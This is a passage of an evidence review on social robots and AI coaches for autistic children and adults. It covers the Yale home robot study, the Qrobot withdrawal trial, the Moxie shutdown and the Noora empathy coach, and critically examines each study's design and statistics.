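| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.89 | 4.46 | +1.22 (p = 0.395) |
| The day it arrived | 15.67 | 3.81 | – |
| The last day with it | 20.89 | 3.79 | +5.22 (p = 0.001) |
| 30 days after that | 18.22 | 5.02 | +2.55 (p = 0.083) |

The children gained 5.22 points over the month with the robot, which is more than one standard deviation. A month later the gain was 2.55 points, and their scores were no longer significantly higher than at the start. Brian Scassellati told Disability Scoop (*‘Social Robots’ Show Promise As Autism Intervention*, 2018) that the children showed "improvements that persisted even when the robots were not around". This is true of the last day of the month with the robot, when the children did better with an adult and no robot, but it poorly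 describes the following month.

The results also don't establish that the gain disappeared. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for each difference, so the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gain runs from roughly −0.4 to 5.5. The children may have kept all of the improvement or none of it. With the same standard error, the drop of 2.67 points after the robot left isn't statistically significant either. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline, since the children happened to score a little worse on the day the robot arrived than they had a month earlier. Measured from the average of those two tests, the gain was 4.61 points on the last day and 1.94 a month later.

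### What else could explain the gain

The study had no parallel control group. It compared the children's progress with the robot to the month before it arrived, when they had their usual schooling and therapy and their scores fell. Ordinary development is therefore unlikely to explain the five-point rise. Scassellati and colleagues say that future trials need better control for practice at the test itself, but practice alone should also have raised scores between the first two tests, before the robot arrived.

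A more serious problem is that a caregiver spent half an hour with the child nearly every day for a month, playing games that required them to talk and to look at the same things. The same games on a touchscreen without a robot might have worked just as well. The Yale team acknowledge that they can't separate the robot's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

In a randomized pilot trial, Srinivasan and colleagues gave 36 autistic children 32 sessions of rhythm games, robot-led movement games or sedentary activities (described in DiPietro, Kelemen and colleagues, 2019, *Computer- and Robot-Assisted Therapies to Aid Social and Intellectual Functioning of Children*). Joint attention improved in the rhythm and sedentary groups but apparently not in the robot group, although technical limitations hampered the robots.

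The Yale caregivers also rated how the child had behaved with them and with other people over the previous 24 hours. Between the first and last days of the robot's stay, average ratings for eye contact, starting communication and responding to it rose by 0.75 to 0.91 points on a five-point scale. The caregivers knew about the treatment, took part in it every day, and may have paid closer attention to these behaviours because of it. On the first day, all 12 rated their child's eye contact with them as 3, so they may have been using 3 to mean "the same as usual". They stopped giving ratings when the robot left, so the ratings can't show whether the changes lasted.

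In a withdrawal design, researchers introduce a treatment and then remove it. If the behaviour improves and then slips back, they have good reason to credit the treatment. But a child is supposed to keep a skill after the treatment ends. The lower scores in the final month therefore make it more likely that the system caused the gain, but less likely that the gain was lasting. Scassellati and colleagues call the study an open-label pilot, meaning that everyone knew who was getting the treatment, and acknowledge that the improvement may deteriorate without continued support.

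Seven years later, part of the team used software to estimate where each person was looking in 156 hours of the home recordings, covering 13 children (Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, 2025, *Gaze Behavior During a Long-Term, In-Home, Social Robot Intervention for Children*). The children looked at their caregivers and made eye contact with them more often in the last week than in the first. But the caregivers looked less at their children as the month went on, and more at the robot and at things outside the session. This shift is worrying if communication depends on both people, as Damian Milton argues.

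Each spell of eye contact also became shorter. Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati count this as an improvement because the pair needed less eye contact before attending to something together. They may be right, but they would presumably have welcomed longer eye contact too, so a change in either direction would have counted as an improvement. The robot was present throughout these recordings, so they can't show whether the pair looked at each other more when it was absent, such as at dinner.

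### Which children gained

Among the nine Yale children, those with lower nonverbal ability gained more on the joint attention test ($r = -0.75$, where −1 would be a perfect negative straight-line relationship and 0 would be none). With so few children, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.94 to −0.17, so the true relationship could be very strong or weak. One unusual child at either end of the range could also change the correlation substantially.

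The children with lower ability also had lower joint attention scores before the robot came ($r = 0.83$ between ability and starting score), so they had more room to improve, as Scassellati and colleagues point out. Some of them may also have scored low on the first day partly by chance, and a return to their usual level would look like a larger gain. Every child had a nonverbal IQ of at least 70, so these results don't show whether the robot would help a child with an intellectual disability.

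A French study of 20 children with severe intellectual disability, Kostrubiec and Kruck's *Collaborative Research Project* (2020), found the opposite pattern, with the robot helping the least disabled children most. In the trials pooled in Kouroupa and colleagues' meta-analysis, children with higher IQs also tended to benefit more, though not significantly. These results needn't contradict the Yale correlation, since a very simple robot and a month of verbal games probably suit different children. Nine children are enough to show that gains vary and to suggest a pattern that a larger trial could test, but too few to decide who should get a robot.

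Children who speak little may well benefit from robot-assisted therapy. *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* compared 12 sessions of NAO-assisted therapy with conventional rehabilitation in 37 children. On average across the aspects of verbal communication the researchers tested, more than twice as many children improved with the robot as without it. All of them finished, and none showed signs of distress. The researchers tested the children only before and after the therapy, so they don't know how long the improvement lasted.

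### Robots that prompt people to talk to each other

Some designers try to avoid the problem of carry-over by having the child practise with people from the start. The robot serves as a "social mediator", drawing the child into contact with other people in the room.

Kostrubiec and Kruck tested a ball-shaped robot, 18 centimetres across, that rolled, vibrated and lit up. Special educators used it to teach children to make requests and take turns, while another adult controlled it from a tablet. The children reacted more positively to its lights and spinning than to human praise, and the educators were enthusiastic. But the children turned to people, touched them or pointed things out to them more often in the control condition, when they played with an ordinary ball. A toy that fascinates children may compete for their attention with the adult holding the tablet.

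Attempts to use robots to get autistic children talking or playing with other children have had mixed results. DiPietro and colleagues describe a study by Huskens and colleagues in which a NAO robot led LEGO sessions for three autistic children and their non-autistic siblings. One child read out the instructions, the other built, and the robot prompted them to cooperate. The autistic children did not collaborate significantly more. They also enjoyed the sessions with the robot less than those without it, while their siblings enjoyed them more. This finding does not support the usual argument that robots suit autistic children especially well.

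In *Effects of a Social Robot Prompter on the Vocal Interactions of Peers* (Pennington, Welch and colleagues, 2023), a robot listened to pairs of autistic children and suggested a topic when the conversation lapsed, such as something they were looking forward to. Of six children, three talked more and took more turns with the robot there, and two talked more and took more turns without it. The sixth said more without the robot but took more turns with it. The study alternated between having the robot present and absent. This design is good for measuring the robot's immediate effect on each child, but it doesn't show whether a pair who have had such prompts will later keep a conversation going by themselves.

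Evidence from families in general is better. *Data from: Social robots as conversational catalysts* (2025) accompanies a study of more than 70 parents and children who read together at home over six sessions. In some families the robot only listened, while in others it joined in, using either a fixed strategy or several it switched between. Parents and children had better conversations about the book when the robot took an active part. Switching strategies worked better when the parent wasn't a native English speaker, and a fixed strategy when the parent was. The study's summary doesn't describe the families as autistic, so the result supports running a similar trial with autistic children but can't replace one.

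Trials in which children with special needs use a robot in a group are rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children’s Social and Emotional Development*, combined 66 studies. Of the 64 effect sizes for children with special needs, including autism, only two came from group use.

### Small talk with a robot for a week

Adults can at least report whether they use what they have practised. In *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025) sent Jibo robots to 25 autistic adults aged 18 to 68 for about a week. A language model wrote the robot's side of the conversation, and a second model checked each line against rules for small talk, such as being brief and keeping to general topics. The second model sent back 65% of first drafts. After 8 to 12 exchanges, the robot told the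 user what had gone well and suggested one improvement.

Between the first and last sessions, the share of conversations that participants started themselves rose from 34% to 64%, and the share of their turns in which they made eye contact with the robot rose from 24% to 51%. The researchers measured both during sessions with the robot, and had no control group or follow-up. They acknowledge that the participants might simply have got used to the robot.

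The evidence that skills carry over from the robot to people comes from interviews. One participant reported using the robot's tips with coworkers to keep conversations engaging, and one parent said their daughter now joined in at the dinner table and asked the others about their experiences. Five parents found that the robot made difficult subjects easier to raise, in one case because it had asked the parent's son how his day was going. These accounts are believable and quite specific, but everyone interviewed knew what the robot was supposed to improve. Noora, an AI coach from Stanford, was tested more strictly. Independent raters scored conversations with people before and after the practice, according to PsyPost's *Stanford scientists AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face to face communication*.

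The small-talk study also shows that improvement can be hard to define. As the week went on, participants gave longer and more detailed answers, and the robot increasingly told them to be brief. By the rules of small talk, they were getting worse. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati think the participants were becoming more comfortable and wanted a more substantial conversation. Nine participants said they soon ran out of small-talk topics.

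Many autistic adults want to get better at small talk. When researchers asked 50 of them which conversational skills they would like to improve, 48 named skills central to small talk, though the question assumed that they wanted to improve something. Most gave practical reasons, mainly making friends and finding or keeping a job.

### How long gains last

Few robot studies follow participants long enough to tell whether skills carry over to people. Raptopoulou, Komnidis and colleagues (2021), in *Human–robot interaction for social skill development in children with ASD*, reviewed 32 studies from 2010 to 2018 and found that few had follow-up sessions or a control group. *A Scoping Review of the Use of Robotics Technologies* covers 19 studies and finds little information on long-term outcomes.

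Pooling the studies doesn't settle whether skills carry over to people. Zhang and colleagues found an average effect of $g = 0.39$ for children with special needs (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.61). But some of the 66 studies measured behaviour such as trust towards the robot, so the average combines carry-over to people with performance with the robot. Results also varied widely between studies, and an estimated 91% of the variation across the whole collection reflected real differences rather than chance.

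Teachers often assume they will have to help children carry skills over from the robot to people. In *Educators' Views on Using Humanoid Robots With Autistic Learners*, special education staff in England described the robot as a "stepping stone". They would introduce it carefully, let the child practise with it, and then help the child move on to human partners. While still using the robot, the child could start working with different staff or in different rooms. The plan also eased some educators' fears that children would come to rely on robots or neglect their classmates. It is a sensible plan, and researchers could test it by giving all the children the robot but only half of them supported practice with people afterwards.

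Among robot trials, the Dutch one offers the most encouraging evidence that gains last. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues found the robot group furthest ahead 12 weeks after treatment ended. The Yale children's average fell over a much shorter period. But the Dutch result relies on parents' ratings and the Yale result comes from only nine children, so neither is a good guide to what usually happens.

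Research on therapy without robots shows that much stronger evidence is possible. *Mechanistic trials, therapy and developmental science* describes a trial of PACT, a therapy that works largely through parents, with 152 autistic preschoolers. At the end of treatment, children given PACT showed less severe autistic behaviour on the ADOS than those given usual care. Six years later, the researchers reassessed 80% of the children, at an average age of ten and a half, and the difference remained. Parents reported lasting improvements in communication, and teachers rated the PACT children as coping better at school.

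## What happened when a home robot was taken away

In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Yibo Meng and colleagues describe an eight-week randomized trial with 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9. Studies of home robots usually start when the robot arrives, but these families already had one, and the researchers asked half of them to put it away. The children who kept the robot became less anxious, while those whose robot was put away showed more interest in other people.

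### The Qrobot trial

Qrobot is a small talking robot shaped like the penguin mascot of QQ, a messaging service run by the Chinese company Tencent. It can turn its head and respond to touch, and it has a screen less than four centimetres across. *SIAT, Tencent release new entertainment robots* (Huang, 2012) dates the first models to 2011 and a children's edition to 2012. No therapist set a programme for using the robot, and guardians said that their children mainly used it for conversation, quizzes, stories and exercises in naming the emotions shown in pictures.

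Every child had a clinical diagnosis of autism, could understand simple instructions and had used Qrobot for at most three months. Meng, Long and colleagues (2026) set this limit partly to avoid taking the robot from children who had come to depend on it, as they explain in *Beyond Usability*, evidently a second report on the same trial. After a first assessment, a computer randomly assigned 20 children to keep the robot and 20 to go without it. Families in the second group stored it out of the child's sight and reach. Most children in the first group continued to use theirs every day or nearly every day.

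Guardians rated each child's empathy, anxiety and social motivation (how much the child seeks, maintains and enjoys company). The children rated their own anxiety and took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which they judge what people are thinking or feeling from pictures of their eyes. The final results cover 19 children who kept the robot and 18 whose robot was taken away.

| Outcome | Who supplied the score | Kept the robot: start → week 8 | Lost the robot: start → week 8 | Effect size at week 8 | Group with the better result |
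|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | Guardian | 35.10 → 30.21 | 32.80 → 41.17 | 1.75 | Lost |
| Emotion recognition (eyes test) | Child | 13.80 → 13.26 | 13.75 → 16.61 | 1.08 | Lost |
| Empathy | Guardian | 37.40 → 34.89 | 34.80 → 40.61 | 0.90 | Lost |
| Anxiety | Guardian | 37.80 → 32.58 | 40.35 → 40.17 | 0.92 | Kept |
| Anxiety and depression | Child | 63.95 → 40.21 | 69.20 → 68.83 | 2.30 | Kept |

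Higher scores are better for the first three outcomes and worse for the last two. All five differences at week 8 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

In interviews, one mother whose son kept the robot said that he used to scream for over half an hour when upset and now calmed down in about twenty minutes. Another said that her son retreated to a corner with the robot when visitors came. A father reported that his son could answer Qrobot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his own sister cried. One boy whose family had put the robot away began bringing his mother picture books in the third week and asking her to read. He also started watching other children at the playground and sometimes tried to join them.

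The children who kept Qrobot gave it an average of 98 out of 100 for usability, and the researchers conclude that frustration with the robot can't explain the poorer social results. But such a high score is surprising. The questionnaire alternates between favourable and unfavourable statements, so a child who strongly agreed with everything would score only 50. To average 98, the five- to nine-year-olds had to strongly agree with almost every favourable statement and strongly disagree with almost every unfavourable one, on statements such as "I found the various functions in this system were well integrated". Adults read the questions aloud to children who needed it, and the score may partly reflect their help.

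### The robot as a bridge or a substitute

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* considers two explanations of what a home robot does. It may be a bridge that lets a child practise skills with an easy partner and then use them with people. Moxie's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, made a claim of this kind in *An eerily human-like robot called Moxie is helping kids’ mental health* (Khan, 2022), when he described socially anxious children who had made friends and stopped talking to the robot. The robot may instead be a substitute that is always available and requires little of the child, who then has less reason to make an effort with people.

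Both explanations predict that a child will like the robot and do well with it while it is in the house. They differ on how the child will behave with people. If the robot is a bridge, children who keep it should do at least as well with people as children who lose it, and children who lose it should keep the skills they have already learned. If it is a substitute, children who keep it should stop improving with people or get worse, and those who lose it should turn to people again.

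The results fit the second prediction better, which surprised Meng and colleagues. They had expected continued use to improve social motivation and emotion recognition as well as reduce anxiety. Their surprise is mildly reassuring, because the teams that ran the robot-dog trial and the Dutch therapy trial both found what they had predicted.

But removing the robot doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. All the children had already used Qrobot, so the ones who lost it may have been using what they had learned from it. A boy who had practised naming emotions for two months might have started doing this with his family only once the robot was gone. In that case the robot would be a bridge, and it would make sense to lend robots to families for a few months. The trial had no group of children who had never owned one, so it can't show whether the children were applying what they had learned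 or recovering from the robot's influence.

The starting point also makes the anxiety results hard to explain. Guardians' ratings of anxiety stayed near 40 throughout in the group that lost Qrobot, but they should have risen if the robot had been keeping the children calm. The children who kept it used it much as before, yet their anxiety fell by five points on the guardians' scale and by more than a third on the children's own scale. Perhaps the calming effect builds up slowly, or extra time with parents made up for the loss of the robot. Families who had just learned they could keep it may also have answered more cheerfully. The social motivation results are similarly hard to explain, because a child whose use of the robot hasn't changed should already have shown much of the substitution at the start.

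### How far to trust the difference

Guardians supplied three of the five scores, and they knew whether their child still had the robot. Those who had taken it away for the study may well have looked for signs that doing so had helped. Believing the robot helped would instead have raised the ratings of children who kept it, but their social motivation fell. The eyes test, which depends less on guardians' opinions, also favoured the children who had lost the robot. Both groups took it three times, so practice is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the test doesn't measure how children treat other people, such as whether they would comfort a sibling.

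A bigger problem is that family routines also changed when the robot was removed. Of the 18 guardians in the group that lost it, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine described more time with tablets or television. The researchers regard these changes as part of a robot's effect on a household, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe what happens in homes. But a parent deciding whether to keep the robot also needs to know what caused the gains, because if they came from the extra reading, the child could do that reading without giving up the robot.

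The groups also differed by chance in the length of the children's history of autism, which averaged 20.8 months in those who lost the robot and 15.2 months in those who kept it. Children with a longer history may have had more therapy and been readier to turn to people. But the results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for length of history and age, so this difference probably isn't the main explanation.

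The size of the effects is harder to accept. Between the first and last assessments, the two groups moved apart by about 13 points on social motivation, roughly twice the standard deviation at the start. Kouroupa and colleagues' pooled estimate for therapy with a robot was an effect size of 0.33. Even if parents did read more, two months without a toy penguin is unlikely to have had an effect so much larger than that of robot therapy.

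The eyes test results are also unusually regular. The researchers estimated that the gap between the groups widened by 3.91 points (95% confidence interval 3.09 to 4.74). With so few children, an interval that narrow implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points around their group's average. The children were young, got about half of the 28 questions right and presumably guessed at many of the others, so one would expect their scores to fluctuate more.

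The two reports also disagree about the main result. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* gives a final social motivation score of 41.17 for the children who lost the robot, while *Beyond Usability*, by Meng and colleagues, gives 37.22. The lower figure reduces the gain since the start from 8.37 points to 4.42. *Beyond Usability* is also inconsistent about group sizes. It counts 40 children who finished, 19 with the robot and 21 without, but its participant table lists 20 in each group, and its test statistic for social motivation fits groups of 19 and 18. The source it cites for its social motivation questionnaire is a sport motivation scale with the same initials.

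Some of these may be clerical errors, and the children who lost the robot did better on social motivation in both versions. But until another team repeats the trial, it is best to treat the direction of the results as plausible but unconfirmed, and to put little weight on their size.

### Comfort and human contact

If the direction of the effect is right, families face a trade-off. The researchers propose a "comfort trap", in which a predictable partner that makes few demands lowers a child's anxiety but gives the child less practice at coping with people, who are unpredictable and expect something back. They present this as a hypothesis because they measured neither the children's tolerance of uncertainty nor how the children spent their time.

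The trial can't show which side of the trade-off matters more. The researchers stress that lower anxiety is a real clinical benefit, and the children's own ratings showed the largest effect in the trial. They also advise caution with these ratings because the children were so young. At the first assessment, researchers had to read the questions aloud to 28 of the 40, including everyone aged five or six. Still, a fall in a child's distress should count for at least as much as a rise in an adult's impression of how sociable the child is.

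The social measures also rest on an assumption about what is good for the child. The boy who took his robot into a corner when visitors came may have been missing a chance to practise greeting people, or he may have found a way to stay in a noisy room without becoming overwhelmed. His mother's account fits both explanations. Only guardians spoke in the trial's interviews, so the children didn't get to explain what they used the robot for or say whether they had wanted more company.

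A designer might be able to keep some of the comfort without the drawbacks. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* suggests activities that need a third person, and sessions that end with a task such as telling a parent what the child noticed about a face. The robot could begin a breathing exercise and then hand it over to the parent, and its sessions could become shorter over the months. The Yale robot already worked partly this way, since its games required a caregiver. The researchers could not test these ideas on Qrobot because it was a commercial product they had no means of changing.

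### Over-reliance and a better test

The trial offers little evidence that the children were over-reliant on Qrobot, a simple robot they had for up to three months. Most seem to have managed without it fairly easily. Several guardians described disappointment at first, but none of the accounts suggests lasting distress. One said the child asked a few times where the robot had gone and adapted after about a week. Average anxiety in this group was no higher at week 4 or week 8 than at the start.

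We can't learn much from this trial about children who have had a robot for years. The three-month limit, though considerate, excluded them, and they were the most likely to have become dependent. Families who feared a bad reaction could also decline to take part. The trial didn't measure compulsive use, such as whether a child could stop when asked or gave up other activities for the robot.

The researchers also did not establish that substitution took place. Qrobot does not record its use, and the families kept no diaries. Substitution would be expected to lower social motivation, and the researchers describe lower motivation as a sign of risk. But a child can want company less and still have as much of it, particularly at an age when adults arrange most of the day.

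A better trial would include children who had never had a robot, to show whether owning one and losing it leaves a child better or worse off than never having one. Children who lost theirs could get a replacement, such as a tablet with the same stories and quizzes. Half the families in every group could also agree to spend an extra half hour a day together, which would separate the effect of parents' time from that of the robot. This design would need many more than 40 children.

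The measurements could improve too. The robot could log its own use, and parents could keep short daily diaries of who or what the child spent time with. Observers who didn't know which group each child was in could score videos of the child playing with a parent or another child, with no robot in the room. The researchers could then return the robots and see whether social motivation fell again. Families in the Qrobot trial could have their robots back after eight weeks, but the last assessment came before that.

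### Robots that companies discontinued

Many more families have lost a robot because its maker failed than because a researcher asked them to put it away. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* discusses three earlier commercial failures. Anki, which made the small robots Cozmo and Vector, had reportedly raised over $180 million. The Yale team had sent families a prototype of Jibo.

The best-documented case is Moxie. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. The robot cost $799 and had been on the market for four years. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains that Moxie used a large language model on remote servers, so it couldn't converse once Embodied stopped paying for them. Embodied's CEO, Paolo Pirjanian,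 blamed the closure on an investor who backed out at the last minute.

Embodied had promoted Moxie for children with ADHD and anxiety as well as autism, according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. Marion Kern, a Viennese psychologist, told heise online that such robots become caregivers, particularly for people who find contact difficult, such as autistic children. Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye to the robot. One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed", in a post that Longreads (2026) quotes from Sara Harrison's feature for MIT Technology Review.

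These reactions look much worse than those in the Qrobot trial, and several differences might explain why. The loss of Moxie was permanent and came with a few days' notice, and some children may have had their robot for years. Moxie also talked far more like a friend than Qrobot did. When an owner called Heather asked whether to keep it on her shelf after the shutdown, it agreed and said, "that way we can keep chatting". A child who believed this would have been disappointed again when the robot stopped talking.

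The videos can't show how common such distress was, since parents whose children weren't upset had little reason to film them. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched social media and found only 11 different videos directly about the shutdown. They chose four that showed distressed children and played them to 72 American adults, who most often held the company responsible. The participants were almost evenly divided on whether someone should have to keep such a service running. Opponents mentioned business realities and the danger of unhealthy dependence. The study is useful on public opinion, but it wasn't designed to measure what happened to the children.

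In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) examined Embodied's announcements and owners' online reactions. They point out that companies often plan a child's first days with a robot in detail but give far less thought to the last ones. Embodied had no structured way of ending the relationship, so parents had to handle the explanations, the technical problems and the grief. The company did write a letter to help parents explain the shutdown and released OpenMoxie, a project meant to keep the robots working. Yang and colleagues criticize OpenMoxie for coming at the last minute, without support, and for requiring technical skill that most families lack.

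Some of the adults surveyed thought a robot should keep its basic functions when the company's servers go offline. Earlier in 2024, consumer groups had similarly asked the US Federal Trade Commission for guaranteed minimum support periods for connected devices. Popular Science doubts that working offline would be practical for a robot like Moxie, which sends every question to a server, though stories and simple games might still work.

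A robot can also lose its importance gradually. *The robot that stayed* revisited families who had hosted a reading robot in 2021, when their children were 3 to 6 years old. Four years later, the children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the 19 families that Yang and colleagues count in the study still had it. Some kept it charged or on display. The study was about preschool reading, not autism, but it suggests that children can remain fond of a robot long after they stop needing it, so attachment alone is a poor sign of over-reliance.

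Moxie's closure was a missed chance to study how children respond to losing a robot. Thousands of children lost the same robot at about the same time, for a reason unrelated to how they were getting on. Researchers already following some of them could have compared heavy and light users before and after the loss, and found out whether the heavy users turned to other people, another screen or nobody. The videos end with the goodbye, so they don't show what the children did afterwards.

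## Practising conversation with a scripted AI coach

Moxie could chat about almost anything, which was probably partly why children grieved for it. With Noora, an AI coach designed by a Stanford team, users practise one skill at a time by answering set statements, and they can't change the subject. The module with published trials teaches what the team call verbal empathy, which means saying something suitable when someone shares good or bad news.

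### How Noora works

Koegel, Ponder and colleagues describe the exercise in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. Noora reads out a statement such as "My current job is too stressful". The user clicks a button to judge it positive, neutral or negative, finds out whether that was right, and then types or speaks a reply. A language model, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, marks the reply as empathetic or not and explains why. A good reply sets off confetti on the screen, an idea that came out of early tests with 20 autistic people. After a poor reply, the user gets encouragement, a criticism and a better answer written by the researchers. For example, the reply "Well mine isn't" gets the comment "Your answer seems like you may not care about me."

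The team prepared about 330 statements in advance. They wrote some themselves and generated others with a language model, and several people checked each one and labelled its emotion. Any statement has too many good replies for a fixed answer key, so the team used GPT-4 to mark replies, giving it instructions and a few worked examples. To make the examples, they had a language model play users with different personalities, picked out the replies that were hardest to judge, and wrote the feedback they wanted for each.

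Koegel and colleagues ruled out open conversation because they worried that autistic users might treat a chatbot as a friend, trust it too much and become more isolated. They also wanted to limit the risk of the model producing false information. Users still practise by responding sympathetically to a machine's statements about a job, an aunt or a dog, but each exchange ends after one reply and some feedback.

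The fixed format also made the marking easy to check. Two raters reviewed 300 of the roughly 4,000 replies from the trial. They agreed with Noora's mark 85% of the time, found its feedback satisfactory 95% of the time, and found nothing abusive. In most of the published disagreements, Noora was too strict. For example, one participant answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." The raters accepted this, but Noora marked it wrong for shifting the focus away from the first speaker. Noora had marked about half of the reviewed replies wrong, so if all the disagreements were of this kind, roughly a third of those replies were acceptable.

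### The trial with 30 people

Koegel and colleagues assigned 15 people to practise with Noora and 15 to a waitlist. Participants were 11 to 35 years old, averaging about 18, and 26 of the 30 were male. All had a formal autism diagnosis and could keep up a conversation for 20 minutes. The researchers excluded six people who already gave empathetic replies more than 60% of the time. The practice group was asked to answer ten statements a day, five days a week, for about four weeks.

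Before and after those weeks, each participant had a recorded video call of about 20 minutes with a specialist in special education. The specialist worked at least five test remarks into the conversation, three with bad news and two with good news, and used different ones in each call. If the specialist mentioned a bad day, "Oh no!" or "Bummer" counted as an empathetic reply, but "Uh huh", silence or a change of subject didn't. In 28 of the 30 final calls, the specialist didn't know whether the participant had used Noora. An independent evaluator, who also didn't know, rescored 20 of the 60 recordings and agreed with the original scores 88% of the time.

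Appropriate replies rose from 16.67% to 50.94% in the group that practised with Noora and from 28.87% to 31.40% in the waitlist group, a statistically significant difference in gains. In a call with five test remarks, the average Noora user would go from about one appropriate reply to two or three. If every Noora user were paired with every person on the waitlist, the Noora user would have gained more in about 84% of the pairs. Two participants went from 20% to 100%, but about a third of the Noora group improved only slightly.

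The paper gives the practice group's average improvement as 37.67 points, but the scores before and after differ by 34.27, and no dropouts could account for the discrepancy. It doesn't change the conclusion.

The assignment to groups matters more. Because of a fault in Noora, the first ten people in the practice group were shown some statements that didn't call for empathy. The researchers removed all ten and recruited replacements, matched to people in the waitlist group. So two-thirds of the final practice group seem to be replacements who weren't assigned by the original randomization, which weakens the protection that randomization gives. The practice group also started 12 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and some of its gain may be a return to its usual level after scoring low by chance on the first call. The final scores alone differ by about 20 points, with a rough 95%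 confidence interval from −4 to 43.

Koegel also edits the journal that published the trial. According to the paper, she took no part in the editorial process.

### What the participants may have learned

Participants improved less with Noora than with people, whereas the usual problem with robots is that users improve more with the robot. Of the 14 who did enough exercises to compare, ten did better in their last 50 than in their first 50, by an average of 13 percentage points. One did equally well, and three did slightly or somewhat worse.

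One of the participants who improved most replied empathetically to 20% of the specialist's remarks before practising, but to 88% of Noora's first 50 statements. This person could already do it most of the time when the app prompted them. Participants also judged the emotion of Noora's statements correctly about 93% of the time. Four weeks of practice may have taught some of them when people expect a sympathetic remark, more than how to make one. That would still be useful, since colleagues don't say when they expect one.

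The improvement carried over to a new person and a new setting, which many robot studies never test. But the task was very similar. In both the practice and the call, someone made a short statement with an obvious emotion, and the participant got credit for a suitable reply. A person who had learned to say "Oh no" to bad news and "Nice!" to good news would have scored full marks. The call didn't test whether participants could follow a friend's story for ten minutes or notice a friend's unspoken distress. Koegel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure effects on jobs or relationships. They also tested participants only once after the practice, so the trial can't show how long the improvement lasts.

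### Would any other practice have done as well?

Extra attention is less likely to explain the gain here than in most robot trials, because the researchers didn't contact participants between the first session and the end of the four weeks. But unlike the waitlist group, the practice group knew they had spent a month on empathy, and they probably recognized the test when a specialist mentioned a twisted ankle. A booklet with the same statements and sample answers, or a weekly conversation with a relative who had read the instructions, might have produced much of the same gain.

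Software often does less well when compared with other training than with no training. *Vocational Training in Virtual Environments for People With Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a systematic review, found that virtual training did significantly better than no training in all four assessments that made this comparison. Against an active control group, it did significantly better in only one of four. The other three differences were not significant, which doesn't establish that virtual training works as well as training in the real world. It may do so, though, and the reviewers find the results encouraging for that reason.

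If Noora worked about as well as a therapist, that would matter because many autistic adults can't get or afford one. Koegel's team had earlier taught the same skill face to face and seen large improvements, but they haven't compared the two methods directly.

### Three interns and a larger trial

For its second study, the team tested Noora in a workplace. According to PsyPost, three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week. Job coaches dropped remarks into ordinary conversation, such as saying that they felt overwhelmed, and recorded the interns' replies. The interns started using Noora at different times, so if each improved only after he started, a shared cause such as a friendlier supervisor would be unlikely.

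The first intern had replied with empathy about half the time before practising, and scored between 75% and 100% afterwards. The second rose from about 29% to consistently high scores. The third had mostly given brief, literal answers, but improved clearly once he could speak to Noora instead of typing, eventually reaching 90%. The interns started practising at different times, which makes it fairly convincing that the practice caused the change. However, the job coaches made the remarks and recorded the replies, and they presumably knew when each intern had begun. Three people are also too few to show how often the training works.

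The larger trial is under the same registration as the first one. FindATrial's *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*, last reviewed in June 2026, gives an estimated enrolment of 540 people aged 11 to 35 at one site, Stanford. The trial covers several modules, and PsyPost mentions others on asking questions, giving compliments and talking the right amount. The target is eighteen times the size of the first trial, so the result could be a series of small trials rather than one large one. The entry rules still require a formal diagnosis and a 20-minute conversation in full sentences, so self-diagnosed adults and people who speak little will again be missing.

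### Job interviews

Virtual job-interview training is a useful comparison, even though its software is older and simpler than Noora, because whether someone has a job is much less a matter of taste than whether a reply is empathetic. Employers who know nothing about the study make the hiring decisions.

In the original version for adults, the user answers questions from Molly Porter, a virtual human resources manager whose manner changes with the difficulty level, according to *The use of virtual reality and augmented reality in psychosocial rehabilitation*. The version for students has two virtual hiring managers. Users fill in an online application and then do practice interviews while an on-screen coach gives feedback, according to Disability Scoop's *Virtual Training May Help Young People With Autism Land Jobs*.

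Smith, Sherwood and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual interview training for autistic transition age youth*, tested the student version with 71 people aged 16 to 26. All received their school's usual help with finding work, and 48 also had the virtual training, which their own teachers supervised. In a conference abstract about the trial, Smith and colleagues report that students averaged about 15 practice interviews over a total of just under three and a half hours. Those with the training improved more in mock interviews, with medium to large effects. Their anxiety about interviews also fell more, though this difference just missed statistical significance, and they gained no more confidence than the others.

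Shenk, Krantz and Shattuck (2022) report both groups' outcomes six months later, and the results of a smaller trial of the adult version, in *Evidence on the Effectiveness of Programs, Models, and Strategies to Support Employment*, a review for the US Department of Labor. A competitive job here means an ordinary paid job alongside colleagues without disabilities.

| Trial and outcome at six months | With virtual training | Without it | Significant at the 5% level? |
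|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: competitive job or volunteer post | 8 of 15 (53%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | No |
| Students: competitive job | 12 of 48 (25%) | 0 of 23 (0%) | Yes |
| Students: any job | 20 of 48 (42%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | No |

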